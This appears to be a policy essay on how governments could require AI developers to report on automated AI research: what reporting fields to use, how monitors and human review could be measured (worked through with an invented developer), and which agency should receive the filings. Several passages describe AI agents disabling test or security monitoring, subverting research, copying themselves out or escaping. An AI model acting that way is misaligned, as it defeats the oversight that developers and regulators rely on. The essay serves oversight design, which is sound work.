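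The second difference is licensing. A bank needs a charter, a reactor needs an operating licence, and a drug trial can't begin while the FDA objects. Regulators therefore know who must report, and they can threaten to stop the activity. AI developers need no permission to train a model or use it in their research. A law can use computing and spending thresholds to decide who reports, but those thresholds don't determine what the regulator should do about a worrying filing. Even a regulator with the power to act may hesitate for months, as supervisors did with the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank.

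AI also has very few companies to compare. There are more than 4,000 banks, and 31 open findings look alarming only when compared with the number at similar banks. With about half a dozen frontier developers, each organised differently, there is no useful average. Anonymity is also difficult, since anyone who follows the industry could guess which company a "typical" figure came from. Some comparison would still work. The warning after Byron required only a fault at one plant and other plants with the same design, and AI companies that all use agents to write training code may well share weaknesses.

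The hardest problem is that nobody agrees on what to measure in automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI each define their own measures, whereas a deposit has a known dollar value and it is clear whether a reactor has tripped. Banking agencies can require every bank to fill in the same form, the call report, because accountants agreed long ago on what most of the lines mean. If a regulator required a similar form from AI companies now, they would put different things in the same box, and the resulting table would look far more precise than it was.

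### What would still work for AI

AI reporting rules could copy these regulators' event triggers more easily than their statistics. The NRC's best triggers are events in which a plant's own safety equipment operates, because these are easy to notice and nobody has to measure the danger first. The AI equivalent would be a monitor shutting down a research agent, or a company halting a training run or withdrawing an internal model for safety reasons. OpenAI's two-week pause after the July break-in would have qualified. A company departing from its own safety framework would be the closest equivalent to a plant exceeding its operating limits.

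Monitors at an AI company may raise thousands of small alarms a day, and a rule that covered all of them would recreate the FDA's 14% problem. The NRC's exception for backups could help. If a second control stopped the agent before it did anything that mattered, the company could log the event without filing a report. A worse problem is that AI developers choose their own monitors, so the company with the weakest ones would have the least to report. Reactor operators can't switch off their protection systems to avoid paperwork, because the licence requires them. Each AI company's filing would therefore need to describe which monitors were running and what share of agents' work they covered, and companies would also have to report any reduction in coverage.

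An approach modeled on the drug brochure would avoid some of the measurement problems. A developer could file a description of how its research agents are known to misbehave and how often, then report anything new, anything worse, and any clear increase. If the description said that agents sometimes disable a failing test to make their code pass, and an agent instead disabled the company's security monitoring, that would be unexpected, even if the description also said generally that AI agents can evade oversight. Companies would not need to count misbehavior the same way, because each would be compared with its own past. The weakness is that each company would write its own baseline, so the body receiving it would have to review it critically at the start, as the FDA reviews a new application.

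Comparisons within a company can also replace some of the comparisons between companies. Trial sponsors compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. An AI developer could likewise report how often serious defects appear in code written by agents and by people, for similar work. That comparison will get harder as people write less of the code, which is a reason to begin early.

The quick call followed by a later written account should transfer to AI companies with little change, as should the duty to mention behaviour the company can't yet explain and the FDA's statement that a report is not an admission. That statement matters because lawyers will tell any company facing a lawsuit, as OpenAI is over the July break-in, to write as little as possible. ARI would go further and promise that the government will never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. I think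 that goes slightly too far if "alone" leaves doubt about whether officials may punish the disclosed conduct, but a statute could settle that in a sentence.

Daily filing is not worth copying for AI companies yet. It suits banks because their cash positions change every day and computers already record them in a standard form, but even with daily filings, regulators would still have missed the final collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Numerical ratings aren't worth copying either, because examiners would have too few AI companies to calibrate a scale from 1 to 5.

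Bank regulators used to choose the date a call report covered after that date had passed, and the same practice would suit AI rather well. A developer that knows it must describe human review on 31 March can arrange for more careful review that week. If the receiving body asked in April how many agents were running on 12 February, and how much of that day's code a person had read, the company would have to answer from its logs.

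## Deciding what a report must contain

A company and its regulator must agree on what counts as reading agent-written code before the company's logs can show how much of it people read. Whoever drafts the reporting form has to define the terms used in each item.

Four groups have published fairly detailed proposals for what such a report should contain, based on different ideas of its purpose. ARI wants Congress to write into law four categories of figures to be reported quarterly, including one on safety, evaluation and oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues) describes 14 measures and identifies four as candidates for confidential reporting to governments: how a company divides its computing power, computing's share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. *What Should Frontier AI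 Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions on models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) calls for a written argument, backed by evidence, that a company's internal models are acceptably safe.

A government needs the figures if it mainly wants to know whether research is speeding up, and the argument if it is more worried about an agent or employee doing serious damage. One report can include both, as long as the drafter knows which purpose each line serves.

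### Which models and which work to count

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for tasks that shape the company's research and infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests, even if the public can use the same model. Delaney and colleagues would cover fewer systems, only those that are riskier than anything the developer has released, because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards, or learned in a new way that makes bad intentions harder to rule out.

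The narrower scope suits a report on hidden dangers but fits automated research badly. If a company releases its best model and its agents keep using that model to write most of the company's training code, the company is as automated as it was before the release, yet it could argue that the model no longer counts. Delaney and colleagues do include released models that have wider access or fewer filters inside the company, so a careful developer would probably keep reporting. ARI avoids the problem by measuring the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category.

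Internal models also change constantly, often through short-lived variants. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report on the riskiest version and explain why the same argument covers the others. That is a sensible way to reduce work on the safety argument, but the figures on automation should still cover every version.

### Figures an examiner could recompute

A field is checkable if an examiner with the company's records would arrive at the same number. This is easiest where the company already keeps the records for its own reasons. Developers reserve hardware months ahead and watch its cost closely, so they should know where their computing power goes. Chan and colleagues would divide it among training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of finished models, and customer use. Comparing internal use with customer use helps to separate automation from growth. If both double, the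 company has probably just grown, but if only internal use doubles, agents are probably doing more of the research.

The drafter also has to choose a unit. Charnock and colleagues would accept operations, hours of chip time, or tokens (the word fragments that models process), averaged over the month before publication. A small model can produce many tokens with few operations, so a company that moved routine work to one could report more tokens and fewer operations for the same month. If every company had to report the same unit, totaled over the whole quarter, none could choose the more flattering figure.

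The easiest figure to check is one of the least informative. Chan and colleagues calculate computing's share of research spending as:

(computing costs for research and development ÷ all research and development spending) × 100

Accountants already produce the figures needed to calculate computing's share of a company's spending. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else devotes 75% of its spending to computing. If it spends another $2 billion on a training run, the share rises to 83%, even though it has automated no more work. Delaney and colleagues list a better comparison, between spending on running models for research and the salaries of human researchers. A training run would not affect that comparison, but it still needs a rule about which prices to use. OpenAI's figure of $2,400 a day in model use for its median researcher is at list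 prices, and the company's own costs are presumably lower.

ARI would accept some company estimates only as a supplement, including researcher-equivalent hours, the time people would have needed to do the agents' work. That limit is right for this estimate, even though it comes closer to what officials want to know. People didn't do the work, so there is no record of their time, and an examiner can question the method but can't recompute the result.

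Logs alone won't show how far an AI system influenced the decision to launch a training run. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short survey to the approval process. The people who sign off would mark whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. They may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, but the survey would leave a dated record that an examiner could compare with the memo. The survey is worth including even though its data are self-reported, because spending and computing figures don't show who is steering the research.

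Charnock and colleagues also want reports to include scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, public tests of research engineering and long programming tasks. An outsider with access to the model could rerun the tests. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on both.

### Describing human oversight

Under ARI's plan, each filing would describe human review against a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The test includes four conditions:

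- People can intervene in an AI system's outputs before these enter the wider research, and they actually do.
- The outputs are few and slow enough for a supervisor to assess each automated action properly.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review procedure keeps material human control over decisions that the system makes by itself.

The company would also report review-sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

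The first condition is the most useful because it covers what agents do in practice as well as what they are permitted to do. Chan and colleagues suggest listing the actions that agents may take without approval, but warn that the list may not match what happens. Managers may grant exceptions easily, or approve actions without reviewing them.

The second condition is too strict to use as a pass-or-fail test. A developer with thousands of agents can't assess every action, so honest companies would fail every quarter and less honest ones would stretch the meaning of "assess". Officials would learn more if companies reported figures under each condition, such as how many outputs each reviewer handled and how long a typical review took.

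A reviewer can also spend an hour on a piece of code without understanding it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that the responsible staff explain a contribution to independent auditors, and that work on it stop if they can't, until they can. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to say. An oral explanation is better evidence, although it takes senior staff time and people may learn to rehearse. The form could include the number of audits and how many people failed.

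Charnock and colleagues would have companies report what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods. This covers less work than ARI's sampling rate but is probably more useful, because a fault in the training pipeline can carry over into the next model. They would prioritise this question along with three others: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safeguards it has.

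They chose these four because the answers would be valuable and place little burden on companies. But this approach leaves the split of computing power, probably the best single sign of automation, off the priority list. Charnock and colleagues worry that disclosing it would reveal research strategy and that a visible shift towards internal use could push competitors to race. These are good reasons to leave it out of a public report, but much weaker reasons to leave it out of a confidential filing.

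### Incidents and the argument for safety

Chan and colleagues want a company to report each attempt by an AI system to subvert the research, with a description, the date, the task, the model's level of autonomy, how the company noticed, and the severity, including the damage a failed attempt could have done. The company would also assess the cause, in particular whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Reasonable people will classify some cases differently, and attempts that a system hides well won't be counted.

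The incident count also depends on how good the monitors are. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitors catch in tests, and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in one quarter, when its monitors catch 80% of test cases, and 45 in the next, when they catch 90%. Dividing each count by the catch rate gives an estimated 50 incidents in both quarters, so the apparent increase comes from better monitoring. This correction assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the test cases, which may be too optimistic.

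Delaney and colleagues organise the rest of the report around two dangers, an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative and an insider who misuses or steals a model. For each danger, the company examines means, motive and opportunity. For an AI system, means covers whether it could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company unnoticed; motive covers how it behaves in tests where it seems to be unobserved; and opportunity covers its access to sensitive systems and the controls around it. For insiders, the company would report how much its internal model adds to what a person could do with public tools, how it vets staff, and how many people have each level of access.

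The part of this argument that relies on a model's lack of capability weakens with every new model. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model in wide use will have both means and opportunity. Their structure is useful to a regulator because it shows which part of the argument a company is relying on. If a company wrote in March that its agents couldn't evade its monitors and in June that they wouldn't want to, the regulator would know that something important had changed, even if the overall risk rating was still "very low".

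They would also make each company present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, state its uncertainty, and explain any missing evidence. The last rule takes little effort to follow and should apply to the whole form, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a company left something out for a reason or by mistake. METR, for example, skipped certain sabotage tests of GPT-5 and explained that the model's limited ability to act as an agent made them unnecessary.

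The design has two gaps as a guide to automated research. Delaney and colleagues deliberately leave out ordinary mistakes, so thousands of accidental faults in agent-written code would not appear in a report. They also measure risk against what people can already do with public AI systems. As public models become more dangerous, a company could truthfully report that its internal models add little risk, even though total risk had grown.

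### The same words for every company

Chan and colleagues warn that combining or comparing figures across companies could mislead if each defines its categories differently. If a person accepts an agent's draft and changes one line, one company might call the result AI-written and another might not. "Human review" can mean a quick glance or a detailed audit.

If Congress fixed the definitions in a statute, they would soon go out of date. ARI would put only the four broad categories in the law and leave subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator. This seems the best compromise, though it lets companies argue for definitions that suit them with less public attention. If the regulator changes a definition, or a company changes its method, the company should report the figure both ways for one quarter so that readers don't mistake the change in counting for a trend.

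A short form drawn from the four proposals might contain these fields:

| Field | What the definition must settle | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by activity | One unit, and where research agents belong | Job schedules and bills |
| Spending on research agents, against researchers' salaries | Cost or list price, and who counts as a researcher | Accounts and payroll |
| Code changes written by AI, and the share that people read, by type of code | "Change", "written" and "read" | Code repository logs |
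| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Which decisions count | Sign-off surveys and memos |
| Actions that agents may take without approval | How to record exceptions | Access settings and approval logs |
| Subversion incidents, with the monitors' catch rate | What counts as an attempt | Incident log and monitoring tests |
| Safety argument, with counterarguments and reasons for omissions | Which models it covers | Evaluation results and methods |

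### A specimen filing

Merrow, an invented developer, reports that its staff and agents made 400,000 changes to its code in one quarter. AI wrote 92% of the changes, and people read 12% of the AI-written ones.

- Changes written by AI: 400,000 × 0.92 = 368,000
- AI-written changes that a person read: 368,000 × 0.12 = 44,160
- AI-written changes that nobody read: 368,000 − 44,160 = 323,840
- Changes written by people: 400,000 − 368,000 = 32,000

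If the numbers are accurate, a regulator could firmly conclude that human reading isn't Merrow's main protection against faults in its code. About 81% of all the changes were written by AI and read by nobody, and these outnumber the changes that people wrote by ten to one. Merrow must be relying on automated tests, on other agents as reviewers, or on luck, and the regulator should ask which.

But the regulator couldn't conclude that Merrow is careless. Suppose that 20,000 of the AI-written changes affect model training or safety monitoring, and the other 348,000 affect things like charts and internal tools. Both of the following cases produce the same filing:

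| | Careful Merrow | Careless Merrow |
|---|---|---|
| Training and monitoring changes that a person read | 19,000 of 20,000 (95%) | 400 of 20,000 (2%) |
| Other changes that a person read | 25,160 of 348,000 (7%) | 43,760 of 348,000 (13%) |
| Total that a person read | 44,160 (12%) | 44,160 (12%) |

A careful company concentrates its people on checking the code that matters most, while a careless one has them checking charts. The form should divide changes by type of code to show this difference.

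The filing also doesn't show how carefully reviewers read the changes. At half an hour per change, 44,160 reviews would take 22,080 hours, or about 42 people working full time for the quarter. At 40 seconds per change, one person could do them all, and the company could truthfully report 12% in either case. Reporting the median reading time would reveal the difference, though reviewers who knew it was being reported might inflate it by leaving a window open.

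The regulator also wouldn't learn whether Merrow's research had sped up. OpenAI makes this point about its own data on code and experiments, which it calls relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones fill more of the researchers' time and limit how fast the research can go. If writing code had taken half of Merrow's research effort and agents made it instant, the research would at most double in speed, however many code changes the agents produced.

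A reported figure can become misleading once somebody turns it into a target. Suppose officials, worried by 12%, announce that they expect 20%. Merrow could have its agents submit 36,800 tiny formatting changes and have staff glance at every one. Staff would then have "read" 80,960 of 404,800 AI-written changes. Merrow could report exactly 20% without lying, though the original 323,840 unread changes would remain unread. The same could happen unintentionally if Merrow sent its reviewers the shortest changes first. The warning sign would be a review rate that rose while the average size of the reviewed changes fell, which the regulator could see if the form also covered size.

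A second filing would help more than a stricter target. Suppose that next quarter Merrow reports 600,000 changes, 95% of them written by AI, and that people read 9% of the AI-written changes. They would have read 51,300, 16% more than before, and Merrow might fairly say it had increased human review, even though the number nobody read would have risen by 60%, to 518,700. The form should therefore collect the numbers of read and unread changes as well as the percentages.

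The regulator most needs some idea of what the unread code contains. Chan and colleagues propose recording defects in AI-written work by level of review, using randomly selected outputs, though they rank this among the hardest measures for companies to collect. Merrow could have experts carefully review a random 2,000 of its first quarter's 323,840 unread changes. At an hour each, this would occupy about four people for a quarter. If they found serious defects in 20 changes, or 1%, the unread code as a whole would probably contain between 2,000 and 5,000 defective changes. The estimate would leave out any kinds of defect the experts missed, but the regulator would learn much more from it than from the 12%.

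## Choosing the government body that receives the reports

An official reading Merrow's filing would need to ask which code changes humans had read, and then understand the answer. Some government offices that might receive such filings have no staff who could understand it, and others have qualified staff but no authority to ask.

### What the office needs

A receiving body needs:

- technical skill, or its staff will accept a figure like Merrow's 12% without asking about the other 88%;
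- legal power to demand answers, since a company can stop volunteering them;
- secure systems, since a file on every developer would show a foreign intelligence service where each one's monitoring is weakest;
- independence from the companies it questions and from politicians who want a particular answer;
- a route to people who can act, or its findings will do as little good as the ones on Silicon Valley Bank.

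These needs conflict. An office close to the President can get a warning acted on within hours, but the President's staff can also pressure it to soften the warning. Technical skill makes independence from industry harder, because most people who understand automated research work for the companies or soon will. For example, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a guide to implementing California's law, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. One of its writers now works at the California office that receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project works at OpenAI.

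### CAISI's skills and weaknesses

Many American proposals give a role to CAISI, the government's AI testing body. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn, but most of the proposals use the older name.

CAISI has the most relevant skill of any civilian office because it has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers since 2024, but it has very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) put the budget at $11 million and showed that the administration had requested $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October. Congress has since passed a stopgap spending law, which normally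 holds agencies to the previous year's level, so CAISI probably doesn't have the increase yet.

Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff by the Institute for Progress's earlier estimate. That is about $457,000 a person, so $10 million would pay for 22 people. For comparison, OpenAI's heaviest user of agents, at $23,000 a day, would use up $8.4 million in a year.

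Reading the filings would take only a small part of the larger budget. Six developers filing quarterly would send 24 reports a year. If four people spent three weeks on each one, including follow-up questions, the work would take about six full-time staff. CAISI could manage that now if the same staff were not also testing new models and advising other agencies. Placing examiners inside the companies would take many more people.

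CAISI's leadership is a more urgent problem than its budget. In April, one director lasted only days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

CAISI can't compel a company to answer. It also has no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary could close it or change its job. In June the House Science Committee advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to put the office into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would protect it from closure, but CAISI would still need a separate power to demand filings.

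CAISI's independence is also in doubt. On 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre.

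A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Other people told the Associated Press that the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. On filings, the critics have the better case, because CAISI needs to be able to warn the White House without the White House managing the people who write the warning.

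CAISI also has a mandate to promote the industry. The budget request says the extra money would help to "accelerate AI innovation" and the global adoption of American AI. The Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion with supervision, and Congress split it in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. The supervisory half became the NRC.

### BIS and the Institute for Progress plan

BIS has the legal power that CAISI lacks, at least until 11 December, when the Defense Production Act is due to expire. It also has long experience handling companies' secrets. But BIS spends most of its budget, which was $191 million in fiscal 2025, on export controls, and its analysts know more about chips than about research agents.

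The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that Congress fund a BIS office as a clearinghouse to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities, sort them and pass them to the agencies concerned. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a coordinator takes in reports of software flaws and alerts the people who can fix them. A clearinghouse would work well for a discovery such as a new hacking skill, because it would be obvious which agency should receive the report. It would need its own analysts to notice a slow rise in the share of research done by AI agents, because no agency is clearly responsible for that trend.

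Fist and colleagues would make the Commerce Department the government's lead on frontier AI and CAISI its hub for expertise. CAISI would test models and advise the agencies responsible for particular dangers, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biology and the Treasury for finance. They consider CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and want it to place staff inside the companies and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. They don't want the law to require automation figures, so Commerce would mostly receive risk summaries and incident reports.

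Commerce already has both the technical expertise and the legal power that a receiving body needs. CAISI could write the questions and read the answers, and BIS could send the questions under its survey power. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested a similar split to the White House, in which CAISI would design the disclosure formats and the government would use the Defense Production Act to compel the reports, though only for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. If Congress renews the Act, Commerce could start without another law.

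Two parts of the Institute for Progress plan need changing. Fist and colleagues would put the Commerce Department in the lead through executive orders, which the next President could revoke, so a statute would be safer. They would also let CAISI sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing power for safety teams. CAISI would then be paying the companies whose filings it checks, so a different office should handle the money.

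Congress also seems to be leaning towards Commerce. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act would both send reports there, and in September senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI as the government's main AI institution, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes in its commentary on the company's June blueprint. A company's choice of regulator deserves some suspicion, but a developer with something to hide would benefit much more from a weak, underfunded CAISI than from a strong one.

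### The Energy Department and the intelligence agencies

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers, scientists with security clearances, and classified networks. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories and can pay more than the civil service, which helps when competing with AI companies for staff. The laboratories would be good at checking a developer's claims about computing power and at testing models for nuclear dangers. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing programme for advanced AI in the department.

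Without such a law, the Department of Energy has no general power to make an AI developer report. It also works with several developers in a federal programme that uses AI for science, and would be reluctant to damage those relationships. The department makes more sense as a source of experts than as the office that receives the reports.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has the most secure systems of any candidate and understands hacking better than any civilian agency. Under the June executive order, its director already sets a classified standard for which models the government wants to see early and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties.

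The NSA can judge how well a model breaks into networks, but reviewing filings on automated research would take a different skill, judging how a company does research, including whether people still understand the code that trains the next model. The NSA also works in secret, so Congress would struggle to tell whether anyone was reading the filings. And it belongs to the Defense Department, which Anthropic has particular reason to distrust.

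### The Anthropic ruling

On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government had previously used that label only for entities tied to foreign adversaries. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for insisting on guardrails that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. She also found that the Pentagon had misread the statute and skipped required procedures.

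The label threatened to shut Anthropic out of defence contracting and put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. Lin stayed the ruling for seven days so the government could appeal. A second Anthropic lawsuit over a related designation was still pending in Washington in early September, according to Faegre Drinker.

The dispute concerned Anthropic's stated policy, not a confidential filing, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials would treat one. But a frank filing could make the next such case harder for a company to win. Lin called the government's actions "illegal and baseless". If a developer had told the Pentagon in confidence that its own AI agents had secretly changed its training code, an official who wanted to punish the company for its politics could cite that change, and a judge would find it harder to call the label baseless.

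Companies might respond by reporting as little as the law allows. But Anthropic told the government about its models' fake visa applications only about six weeks after the ruling, so one bad experience with the Pentagon didn't stop it from talking to other officials. The ruling may have helped by showing that courts would intervene.

The simplest protection is to separate the office that reads filings from the offices that buy from the companies. Congress could also bar agencies from basing contracting decisions on a filing. The bar would need an exception, because the army should know if a filing reveals that someone could tamper with a model it uses. Officials could misuse the exception to punish a company they dislike, but they would at least have to identify a specific defect and defend their reasoning in court.

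### The White House task force

The Super Intelligence Force has the best access to people who can act on the reports, because several of those people are members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission leads it with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

The task force is the worst candidate to read quarterly filings. Cabinet members won't study job schedules and review rates, and the White House has not published a staff list or a budget for the task force. No statute created it, so it could end with the administration. Its members also negotiate with the companies and answer to a President who has called for self-policing. An office that has read the filings should send the task force urgent warnings and a short summary each quarter.

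### A new regulator

Congress could design an office with all the right features, including its own budget, power to question companies, rules against staff moving straight to industry, and a duty to warn named officials. The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary would partly fit this design, but would be a political appointee inside an existing department.

Starting an agency takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later with staff and powers transferred from other regulators. A new AI office would have fewer existing regulators to draw on. Legal protections for an agency's independence may also fail. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to be insulated from the White House, but President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

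A new office inside Commerce, built around CAISI's staff, would avoid most of the delay. It would be less independent because it would answer to a cabinet secretary, but Congress could partly offset this by giving the office's head a fixed term and the right to report directly to congressional committees.

### State and foreign offices

California's Office of Emergency Services has been receiving risk summaries since January, longer than any federal office. It mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters, and it hosts the state's cybersecurity centre, so it has experience with sudden incidents, but quarterly summaries from AI companies are new to it. SB 53 does not expressly allow the office to send follow-up questions, and the state attorney general enforces the law. The guide by Ziosi and colleagues describes how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that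 will shape how California manages AI risks for years, which suggests the office was still settling its methods in November.

New York's new office is better placed because it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers and has required them to report cyberattacks since 2017. The department's staff know how to question a company about a confidential report, although they will have to learn what to ask about AI.

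The EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Its powers mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a model that only the company's own researchers use. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also finds important limits in the EU's incident rules, and warns that regulators could miss events like the Hugging Face break-in if they read those rules narrowly.

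LawAI also points to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets European regulators share confidential information with American counterparts if the two sides have signed a confidentiality agreement. If Congress keeps failing to pass a law, the US government could end up in the odd position of learning about American companies' research from European regulators.

| Body | Technical skill | Power to demand answers | Secure systems | Independence | Route to action |
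|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Good, with few staff | None | Fair | Weak since the White House stepped in | Good, through the White House |
| BIS | Strong on chips, limited on AI research | Strong, if Congress renews the Act | Good | Fair | Good, through the Commerce Secretary |
| Energy and its laboratories | Good | None in general | Very good | Fair, as a partner of the companies | Fair |
| NSA | Excellent on hacking | None over AI research | Very good | Weak, as part of the Pentagon | Very good |
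| White House task force | Unknown | None of its own | Very good | Weakest | Best |
| New regulator | Congress would have to fund it | Whatever Congress grants | Would take time to build | Potentially the best | Depends on the statute |
| California | Limited | Limited, through the attorney general | Fair | Good, from Washington | State officials only |
| New York | Strong on examination, new to AI | Good | Good | Good, from Washington | State officials only |
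| EU AI Office | Good | Strong, for models on the EU market | Good | Good, from Washington | European officials only |

### One recipient or several

ARI says the government could have one body examine developers, perhaps with the hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, or split the work among several agencies led by the Commerce Department. ARI is right that either could work for examinations, since a biologist and a cybersecurity expert can inspect the same company on different days. But the value of filings comes from reading them together, which favors sending them to a single body.

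Suppose a developer has 1,000 research agents and reports 12 incidents in one quarter, then has 3,000 agents and reports 18 incidents in the next. An office that receives only incident reports would see a 50% increase. If it also received the number of agents, it would see that the rate had halved, from 12 incidents per thousand agents to 6, and could ask whether the agents had improved or were being monitored less closely.

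Congress is heading towards sending reports to several government bodies, mostly by accident. Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a company that shuts down a model or cuts off a dangerous user to report to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. If both bills passed along with the FRONTIER Act, a company that shut down an escaped agent might have to report to Commerce under two laws and to Homeland Security under a third, besides telling the task force immediately under the October instruction. Each office would use its own definition of an incident, so officials comparing reports might count one escape as three or mistake three escapes for one.

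Duplicate filings would take some staff time, which the companies can spare. The bigger problem is that lawyers would have to make the four versions consistent, and the safest way to do that is to put very little in any of them.

Having several recipients does offer some protection. If the White House told a federal office to stop asking questions, California and New York could continue. A single collection point would also attract spies. Commentators raised that objection to Gold Eagle, the administration's clearinghouse for software flaws, according to Faegre Drinker. They also doubted that the coordination centre behind it could handle the number of reports AI tools would generate. By mid-August the administration had reduced the project to a sorting layer on top of an existing system. Automated research would produce only a few dozen filings a year, so the workload would be less of a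 problem, but the security objection would still apply.

Banks submit the call report once, to a shared repository used by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Comptroller of the Currency. AI developers could likewise send one form to Commerce, which would pass the relevant parts to the NSA, Energy and the states. The states would keep their own power to demand answers in case Commerce stopped asking. One official at Commerce should be responsible for reading the whole filing, or each agency will assume that another has done it.

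### Signs of a poor choice

The clearest sign that the receiving body lacked the skill or time for the job would be if it asked no questions after the first filings. For example, it might file away a report like Merrow's without asking what kinds of code people had read. Congress could test this cheaply by having auditors send the office a few invented filings with similar gaps and count the questions it asks.

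Staff may also know what to ask but lack the power to get an answer. A company could ignore their letters or reply that the law requires only a summary. This is already a risk in California. If it happened, the record would contain an initial question but no follow-up.

A badly placed office would lose staff as well as authority. CAISI's turnover this year is a warning, because a developer can stall until an examiner who stays only three months has left. If most departing examiners went to the companies whose reports they had been reading, Congress should check whether they had started asking those companies easier questions before they left.

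If filings grew shorter after an agency punished a developer, that would also be evidence that companies had stopped trusting the office that receives them. If the Commerce Secretary or the task force kept learning about escaped agents from newspapers when the office already had the reports, the office would have no working way to pass information to anyone who could act.

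## Deciding what stays confidential and keeping it secure

If the receiving body ignores a worrying filing, nobody will know unless someone outside the government can also read it. Publishing the filings would fix this, but rival developers and foreign intelligence services would read them too. Lawmakers therefore have to decide item by item what to make public, and officials have to protect the rest, which American regulators have recently struggled to do.

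### The case for publishing

Outsiders can test a published figure and use it in ways that officials didn't anticipate, as economists did with banks' call reports in 2023. If OpenAI published its agents' success rates and the number of tasks for each type of task, forecasters could estimate how much of this year's rise in the overall success rate came from better models.

Publication also limits what officials can hide. CAISI has reportedly already been told to stop publishing its test results. An administration that wants American AI to succeed would have similar reasons to keep quiet about a quarter in which human review collapsed. Fist and colleagues argue that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to redirect resources across industry and government if automated research becomes dangerous. Voters can't judge how well those leaders respond without knowing what information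 the leaders had.

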